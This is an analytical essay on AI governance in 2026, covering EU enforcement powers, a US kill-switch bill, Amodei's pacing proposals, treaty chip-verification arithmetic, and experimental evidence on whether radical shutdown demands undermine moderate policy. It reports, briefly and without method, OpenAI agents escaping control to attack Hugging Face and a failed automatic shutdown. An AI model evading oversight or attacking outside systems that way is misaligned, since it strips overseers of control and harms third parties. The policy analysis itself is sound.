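In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect AI models due for release there, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US congressman Ted Lieu's website. Under the AI Act, which grants these powers, the European Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so, and tell the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.

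The Commission can both investigate a danger and act on it, which no outside evaluator can do. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The law mainly covers models that developers place on the European market. A company could keep a dangerous model out of Europe and still use it in California to build the next one, leaving the Commission with little to restrict. The research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a power to withdraw products would have been poorly suited to stopping the attack. The Commission has more influence over a finished model whose developer wants European customers, and a developer that expects close inspection in Europe may add safeguards that benefit everyone.

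### The American kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

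The bill requires a working shutdown switch and creates a power to order its use. Both matter, as OpenAI found in September when its automatic shutdown failed.

But the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, and OpenAI's September incident also occurred during a test of an unreleased model.

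The revenue test could leave another gap. A system is covered only if it cost more than $100 million to train. If an operator offers it to others, it must also have earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the rule would exempt a new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about what it can do. Congress could fix this by counting the developer's total revenue, as California does.

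Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, which is too slow for an emergency halt. The department would depend on that report unless it had another source, such as evaluators inside the company. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $840 million over six weeks. If a halt of that length would lose the developer $2 billion in business, defiance would be cheaper, unless a court also threatened the company or its executives with contempt.

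In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January.

### Amodei's two plans

In his essays of September and November 2026, Amodei moves from voluntary access for outsiders towards a government power to stop work. The September essay proposes three steps: placing evaluators inside each company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The proposal is meant to give developers enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers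 much about controlling dangerous ones. After the Hugging Face attack, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

His November outline for legislation would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the relevant passages. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check whether the companies' safeguards worked as described.

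This is the most complete of the American proposals because it connects people who could see a danger early with an agency that could act on it before release. But it does not define unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements whatever the process, because no one can measure the risks well, but still prefers the government's judgement to the companies'.

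Amodei also proposes a halt that would not require anyone to prove danger. A developer that built a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. The halt would cover only this especially risky use, so the developer could still test the model or make it safer. Embedded evaluators could check the logs to see whether researchers were respecting the wait.

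In a model by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are median estimates with a wide range. The assumption that the wait applies to every improvement is generous, since a company might divide one large advance into several small ones, none "significantly greater" than the last.

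Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed training. Lifland describes this as a six-week delay to one pre-training run, although CyberScoop described a delay to a model's release. In his model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. A halt that stops the wrong activity can therefore last for weeks and barely affect progress. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, a quantity that inspectors could measure without judging how dangerous a model was.

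Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as adding that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Both measures would offer some protection if the federal agency failed to act.

Congress has adopted none of this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled but may move when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. President Trump could still resist, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

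### A treaty with a trigger

An American law could stop an American company but not the same work in China. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Amodei appears more confident that domestic measures would be enough, although he wants any joint pause to include China.

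The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in TIME would let development continue until public AI safety institutes called for a halt. Governments would give up much less at first than under an immediate ban, so they may find it easier to sign. It would also make the institutes' task harder, because a government whose own company was ahead might withhold a worrying result, and one whose companies were behind might exaggerate it. Requiring the institutes to agree unanimously would let any one of them prevent a halt, but a powerful state might refuse to sign if a majority could decide.

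Verification would have to start well before the trigger. If inspectors began counting chips only after the institutes had called a halt, a government could already have hidden some. A conditional treaty therefore postpones the economic cost of stopping but needs almost the same inspections as a ban. The 2025 proposal for an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence relies on tracking chips, checking what they are used for and prohibiting some research, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

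A rough calculation shows what inspectors would have to find. Suppose that a treaty prohibited training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. The prohibited run would then take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds on one chip,

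or about 2.9 million days. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need eight years, one with 10,000 would need about nine and a half months, and one with 100,000 would need only a month. Inspectors could therefore tolerate some missing chips, but not tens of thousands. A site with 10,000 would draw somewhere around 15 megawatts, as much as a small town, which makes it possible to find but not conspicuous.

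The margin shrinks as technology improves. Newer chips are several times faster, and if training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a training run a third the size will produce an equally capable model a year later. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly or accept more dangerous models. Inspectors also cannot tell from chip counts whether researchers are inventing better methods, so they would need interviews, protected informants and perhaps access to the companies themselves.

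Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Missiles were easier to check in one respect, because inspectors of AI chips would need to know what the chips were computing as well as how many there were. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and governments could track them from the factory. The small number of factories would also give the treaty's members some control over countries that stayed outside, as long as those countries had not already built up a large stock of chips.

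No government has accepted a treaty of this kind. The United States and China have taken a smaller step. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes. The hotline could carry the kind of warning that *Coordinated Pausing* requires developers to give each other, but neither country would have to stop anything after receiving one.

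## How could demands for a shutdown weaken modest safety policy?

Demands for a total shutdown could make modest rules look extreme, reduce the credibility of people who warn about AI, and take time and allies away from bills that might pass. These effects are plausible, but there are serious counterarguments to each, and the damage probably depends largely on how a demand is worded. A conditional shutdown commitment avoids most of these problems, but a developer can fail to keep it.

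A maximalist shutdown demand is a call to stop or ban advanced AI development outright, without waiting for a trigger. Incremental safety policy means limited measures such as published frameworks, incident reports, audits and outside testing.

### What the demands have said

The best-known demands differ widely in what they would stop and for how long. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Much of the letter proposed incremental policy, such as a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, and liability for harm. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute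 said it did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and all large training runs, then cap the computing power anyone could use and keep lowering the cap, with no exemption for militaries. He argued that countries that joined such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

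Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, developed the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. They propose, among other measures, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. On the book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they insist on strict enforcement, but in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* they ask readers to treat their specific measures as first drafts.

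The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would not require anyone to switch off an existing model, and it would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably and strong public support for doing so.

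The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a much lower threshold than the 2025 statement. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person could sign the 2025 statement and oppose this bill without contradiction, because matching people at many tasks is far easier than outperforming everyone at nearly all of them.

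The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

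Much of the criticism concerns the bill's list of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Its author, Del Schlangen, points out that the sponsors say in their press release that today's models are automating research to build smarter AI. By their own account, therefore, the bill would outlaw models that companies already have.

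Schlangen also complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection would rule out every capability trigger, including sensible ones. The point about existing models is harder to answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but another of the listed traits is the capacity to deceive humans, which most chatbots arguably have. The list is written as a set of capability triggers, but it works as an immediate ban because current models already meet some of them.

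### Guilt by association

A legislator who hears that people worried about AI want to bomb data centres may become suspicious when one of them asks for audits. Radicals can reduce or increase support for moderates, which social scientists call a radical flank effect.

A contributor to the 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, who favoured a conditional pause, expected public campaigns for a pause to weaken modest safety policy. Campaigners can convey only a few words to millions of people, so the public would hear "pause" and miss the conditions. AI risk would become controversial, and governments that might have acted quietly would become deadlocked. The contributor saw a worrying precedent in molecular nanotechnology. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, also warned that self-replicating machines might get out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley later accused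 him of frightening children, and many mainstream researchers kept their distance from his whole programme.

Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* shows how easily demands for a shutdown could weaken modest AI safety policy. He proposed airstrikes as a way to enforce an international agreement, but a reader could remember only the airstrikes. In comments on the forum's copy, one reader noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing, and another was alarmed that such a prominent member of the community was calling for military strikes. If a sympathetic audience reacts like that, people campaigning for incident reporting may first have to explain that they don't support airstrikes.

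The usual reply is that a radical demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued in the same debate that an "outside game" of public pressure can help people who negotiate with companies and officials. A company that fears a ban may accept audits. The forum contributor agreed that this had worked for other causes but doubted that it would work for AI, where good policy is complicated. Companies might replace safety research with public relations, and governments might choose symbolic measures, much as some have replaced plastic bags with paper ones. This worry is reasonable for technical research, which outsiders struggle to judge, but less convincing for incident reports or outside testing, which voters can easily understand.

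Some opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill distinguished it from milder measures. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank, called many of the worst risks speculative and warned that China would not stop, but he still wanted Congress to keep strengthening safety research, testing and security. This is only weak evidence that proposing a ban makes testing look moderate. Castro endorsed work that government and companies were already doing, not new legal duties for developers, and he might have said the same if nobody had proposed a ban.

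The fear of deadlock was also more persuasive in 2023, when officials could perhaps have agreed on some rules without much publicity. Once OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, people were going to argue publicly about AI safety whatever Yudkowsky or Sanders said.

### Warnings that do not come true

Critics of warnings that AI will kill everyone fear that the public will eventually treat all such warnings, including careful ones, as false alarms. Yudkowsky, for example, wrote in 2023 that everyone will die if development continues, and it has continued without that happening so far. A forum contributor complained of campaigners who attract attention with wildly overconfident claims. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, thinks the Sanders-Casar bill concentrates too much on hypothetical future dangers at the expense of current ones (*The new Sanders-Casar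 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026).

The 2023 letter gave no date for a disaster, so the absence of one so far does not prove it wrong. Yudkowsky's warning concerns AI far more capable than people, so surviving alongside weaker models does not refute it either. But no one can confirm his warning in time to act on it, and people who remember only the headline may count every uneventful year against it.

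Exaggerated warnings lose much more credibility when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% and that it is zero. If the decade passes safely, the listener should lower the probability that the warning was right from 50% to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). If the warning had put the risk at 95%, the same safe decade should lower that probability to about 5% (0.025 ÷ 0.525). Many listeners will not reason this carefully and may remember both warnings as failed prophecies, but someone who gave modest odds can at least point to what they said.

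People who believe a halt is necessary still have a strong reason to say so. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argues that members of the public who are willing to consider stopping deserve an honest account of what it would take. Softening the claim is also risky, because if a campaigner who asks only for audits is found to want a ban, opponents can present the audits as a pretext. Campaigners can say that development should stop while admitting that they might be wrong about the danger.

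An incident can make safety warnings more credible to some people but look like marketing to others. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that researchers who had called for a slowdown felt vindicated after the Hugging Face attack. Soares called the attack a warning shot against making models smarter. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, noted that OpenAI needs to raise money and that its investors hear stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones.

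### The first step towards a ban

Opponents can use a radical demand to argue that every smaller rule leads to it. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, portrays the AI industry as Sanders's excuse for more government control. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. That phrase could cover a worldwide ban, but also an agreement on inspections or a shared testing standard.

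This kind of argument is sound only if the small measure makes the large one more likely, as some measures do. A government that tracks AI chips and licenses training runs already has much of what it would need to prohibit those runs, and both the 2023 letter and Yudkowsky's article call for tracking. Incident reports are different because they give officials information but no power to stop a model. A critic can fairly call chip tracking a step towards a ban, but would have to explain how a 15-day reporting deadline leads to one.

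Advocates sometimes strengthen the suspicion. In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) drafted a moratorium on building new AI data centres, and the draft's findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. People who had signed the letter to get a six-month pause on larger training runs could now see it used to justify a halt to construction.

Casar's next proposal had a similar problem. In November he suggested a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he thought some Republicans might support it. But when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, Reason reports. That let Schlangen apply his criticism of the larger bill to the smaller one. Schlangen also noted that the larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A narrow bill with its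 own definition would be easier to defend.

People who support radical demands reply that opponents call moderate bills extreme anyway. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of very expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut them down. Critics in the technology industry warned that the bill could send developers to prison, which its sponsor called false. The warning is a good example of exaggeration, but it came a year after the letter and the TIME article, so we can't tell from it what critics would have said without them. Money is a better reason to expect hostility, because a company that would have to pay for audits has an incentive to call them extreme whether or not anyone makes radical demands.

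### Time and allies

Congress can consider only so many bills, and campaigners can work on only a few. Scribner lists three narrower proposals that were before Congress in September (the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act) alongside a permanent ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on narrower rules.

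A demand can also lose the support of people who want most of what it contains. Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and would bind only the United States. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, under which companies could develop systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority that they had sufficient control. This wording would still prohibit such systems by default, but it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only Congress could lift the bill's ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, likewise praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted a "more measured approach".

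Other potential allies think a halt would itself be harmful. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 forum debate, argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly by letting less careful developers catch up. She was also more optimistic than most pause campaigners about making AI safe. Better wording would not win her over, because she objects to the effects of a pause rather than to the effects of demanding one on other policies. As a result of such disagreements, people who might have lobbied together for outside testing can end up on opposite sides of a debate about pausing.

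How much this matters depends on how much good modest policy would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign group could raise a reporting bill's chance of passing from 30% to 40%, or a ban's chance from 0.5% to 1%. The gain is ten percentage points for the bill and half a point for the ban, so working on the ban is better only if the ban would do more than 20 times as much good. Someone who thinks reporting will prevent many serious accidents should choose the bill. Yudkowsky would choose the ban. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him as calling any result short of an effective shutdown treaty a "sad little consolation prize", although in 2023 he granted that a six-month pause would be a small improvement.

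The calculation assumes that the group's effort is fixed, but a bold demand may attract people who would never have campaigned for reporting deadlines. Employees at leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted the announcement as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy, and noted that he and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had both campaigned against data centres.

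The 2025 statement attracted an even wider range of people. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. This is good evidence that a call for prohibition need not drive allies away. It is weaker evidence about the bill, because signing one sentence with two conditions is a much smaller commitment than supporting prison terms and a new government department.

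### Promises that nobody keeps

If a developer promises to shut down after a certain event and then doesn't, people may stop believing such promises. They may also conclude that the event was harmless, since the company that had called it dangerous kept going. Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument about Anthropic's withdrawn promise. Campaigners can do similar damage by declaring that some event must lead to a shutdown, then choosing a new event when the first one happens and no one stops.

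Sanders and Casar take a different view, in which broken promises lead the public to want a law. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, they quote promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. They assert that none of the companies took meaningful steps to keep its word, and present the bill as a way to hold them to it.

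The accusation is too sweeping. OpenAI had paused some of its work on Astra in August, as its framework required. Meta broke its conditional promise only if the condition was met, and the press release does not show that it was. But the release does show how an unkept promise could hurt modest policy without making anyone indifferent. Voters who trusted voluntary commitments and felt cheated might also distrust a law that relies on developers' own frameworks and reports, and demand a ban instead.

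### Which arguments apply to a conditional commitment?

A conditional commitment does less than a ban to discredit modest safety policy by association, because people who expect no danger can support it without giving up anything they want. That advantage disappears if the trigger is so low that existing models already meet it. The word "shutdown" could also frighten people who do not read the condition, so a developer might do better to name the activity it would stop.

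Years without visible harm do not discredit a conditional commitment, because "We will stop if a model can do X" does not predict that any model will be able to do X. The commitment risks losing credibility later, when a test triggers a halt and the public sees no harm, which is why Karnofsky expected a lone pause to look like a false alarm.

The arguments about first steps and lost time apply to a bill that would make shutdown promises compulsory, but hardly to a voluntary promise, which gives the government no new power and takes up no time in Congress. Opponents could fairly say that such a bill creates a power to stop AI, though a clear resumption condition would limit that power and make it harder to portray as a permanent ban.

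By contrast, the damage from unkept promises comes almost entirely from conditional commitments, because nobody breaks their word if Congress rejects a ban. A developer can reduce this risk by promising less, reporting publicly whether each trigger has been met, and explaining any decision to continue. Vague wording does not protect the company, because people who thought they had heard a promise will still feel that the company broke it.

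Each argument makes a claim that researchers could check, at least in principle.

| Argument | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt by association | People who hear about a ban become less willing to support audits or incident reports | Their support stays the same or rises |
| Failed warnings | After a quiet period, people also lose trust in those who gave modest odds | They lose trust only in those who predicted near-certain disaster |
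| First step to a ban | Undecided legislators cite the ban as their reason for rejecting a smaller bill | Opponents made the same charge before anyone proposed a ban |
| Lost time and allies | Sponsors or campaigners abandon a smaller bill to work on the ban | They work on both, or the ban brings in new people who support both |
| Unkept promises | After one developer breaks a promise, people disbelieve other developers and lose interest in the danger | They disbelieve developers but become more willing to support binding rules |

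These claims are hard to test by watching what happens after a radical demand, because the event that prompted the demand can also change support for modest policy. The Hugging Face attack prompted calls for both a ban and narrower rules, so support for the narrower rules could have risen afterwards even if the calls for a ban were hurting it. A fair test has to compare people who have heard the radical demand with similar people who have not.

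## Does the evidence show that radical demands hurt moderate ones?

The evidence does not show that demanding an AI shutdown reduces support for modest rules, though it can't rule out a small effect. In the most relevant experiments, one group's radical aims made almost no difference to support for a moderate group in the same movement. Extreme protest tactics reduce support for the protesters and sometimes damage the wider cause. In polls, most Americans want modest AI rules, and many would also accept a pause. The political history since 2024 is harder to interpret because incidents, lobbying and elections also affected what politicians did.

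### Radical tactics and radical aims

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of radical aims and radical tactics separately in online experiments. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group's aims were radical and, independently, whether its tactics were. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

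The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, concerned animal rights. The radical aim was to end all human consumption of animals, and the moderate one was to improve conditions on factory farms. Activists with radical tactics poured blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, concerned climate change. The radical aim was to stop using all fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and buildings over 15 years. Activists with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

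The table gives average support for the moderate group. The figures for aims are simple averages of the two relevant conditions.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| Radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Moderate aims | 5.11 | 71.0 |
| Radical aims | 5.15 | 71.5 |

In both experiments, reading about radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time. Participants who had read about vandalism or violence saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

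Radical aims had no clear effect on support in the climate experiment. The difference was half a point, and the data are compatible with a fall of about two points or a rise of about three. This is the most relevant result for AI policy because a demand to ban advanced AI is a radical aim, and it suggests that serious damage to support is unlikely.

This evidence has limits. Participants rated the two climate aims 26 points apart on a 100-point scale of radicalness, but the two sets of tactics 46 points apart, so a more radical aim might have had more effect. Every participant also read about another group, so the experiments don't show how the moderate group would have done alone. Simpson and colleagues also warn that reading about two groups in quick succession makes a contrast between them more likely. In politics, people may hear about the two groups weeks apart, and opponents may work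 hard to present them as one.

In the animal rights experiment, radical aims cut support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53 on the seven-point scale, about twice the fall that radical tactics caused. People who campaign for an AI ban may therefore limit their own support much more than anyone else's.

### When protest costs the wider cause support

Two of the same researchers had earlier found that extreme protest does broader damage. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. People supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property, whether the movement was for animal rights, against Donald Trump or against abortion. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the movement's central cause less. They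 tended to see the protests as immoral, feel less connected to the protesters, and then identify less with the movement.

These results are compatible with those of Simpson and colleagues, because a movement can lose support while a separate moderate group within it gains some. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger survey experiment, in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the fall. The researchers found no sign that a moderate climate group benefited, which is harder to reconcile with the findings of Simpson and colleagues.

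A British study surveyed 1,415 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to identify with Friends of the Earth and support it. Studying a real protest is more realistic than asking people to read about an invented group, but the study had no comparison group because everyone in Britain could hear about the protest. The United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight and could also have raised support.

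Other studies found neither harm nor benefit to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics could alienate people from the activists but did not reduce support for climate action. Joly, a researcher in Berlin, found a similar result in a survey experiment on obstructive climate protests.

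Extreme tactics therefore usually hurt the people who use them, but their effect on everyone else varies. The French study deserves particular weight because its sample was large and representative. It is a good reason for AI safety campaigners to avoid blockades and vandalism, but it did not test the effect of radical demands made politely.

### How far the protest findings apply to policy demands

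Most demands for an AI shutdown have come in letters, books and bills, so the findings about radical aims apply to them better than those about radical tactics do. Some activists have gone further, such as the Stop AI members who blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Yudkowsky's article about airstrikes is harder to classify. He proposed a government policy and attacked nobody, but *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the 2020 research, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic.

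The protest studies also mostly measured support for groups rather than for the rules legislators would vote on. People can like a moderate group more without becoming more supportive of the law it wants. Simpson and colleagues found no change in support for climate policies after radical tactics, even though support for the moderate group had increased.

Research on bargaining also suggests that a radical demand could help. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked university students to chaperone young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and only 17% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Among students who heard the larger request described but didn't have to refuse it, 25% agreed to the trip.

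A second experiment suggests why the technique might not work in AI policy. When one person made the large request and somebody else made the small one, only about one student in ten agreed to the small one, fewer than when nobody had made a large request. The technique seems to work because the requester makes a concession and the other person feels obliged to return it. If Yudkowsky demands a worldwide shutdown and a different campaigner asks for incident reports, nobody has conceded anything. Casar came closer to the successful version in November, when he suggested a narrower bill after proposing a broad one. Even then, an AI company deciding whether to accept an expensive law has much more at stake than a student asked to give up an afternoon.

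### Experiments with warnings about AI

Critics such as Marcus worry that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people five news headlines, with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

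Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such fall in the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 participants. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

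The distraction argument therefore looks weak, at least for a single exposure to a few headlines. But these results concern how people rate dangers, and someone can stay worried about bias while becoming less supportive of AI legislation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna's summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, addresses policy more directly. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. She then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development, and a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

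The frightening article raised support for a pause the most. All three articles raised support for the agency, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Making readers more willing to pause AI did not make them less willing to regulate it. Johanna urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had little experience of such studies. Only one article represented each mood, so other features of the articles could explain the differences. Readers may also respond differently to a politician or campaigner demanding a ban than to a frightening article.

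Drawing on a message test with 1,063 people and earlier research, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction campaigns miss a chance to recruit people, but that doesn't show that such campaigns turn people against audits.

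The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk as details of the Hugging Face attack came out. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups of conservatives and liberals reacted to the firm's scripts. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the attack, and both groups found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

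Participants in the first round supported six specific measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing, incident reports and a compulsory "kill switch". Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more receptive to particular rules. These responses suggest that support for moderates' proposals doesn't depend on winning the argument about extinction. The firm changed other parts of the script between rounds and recruited different people, so the results don't show precisely how much the attack itself persuaded participants.

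### What voters choose when a ban is on offer

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June and asked them to choose between two policies in each of three pairs.

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
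| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
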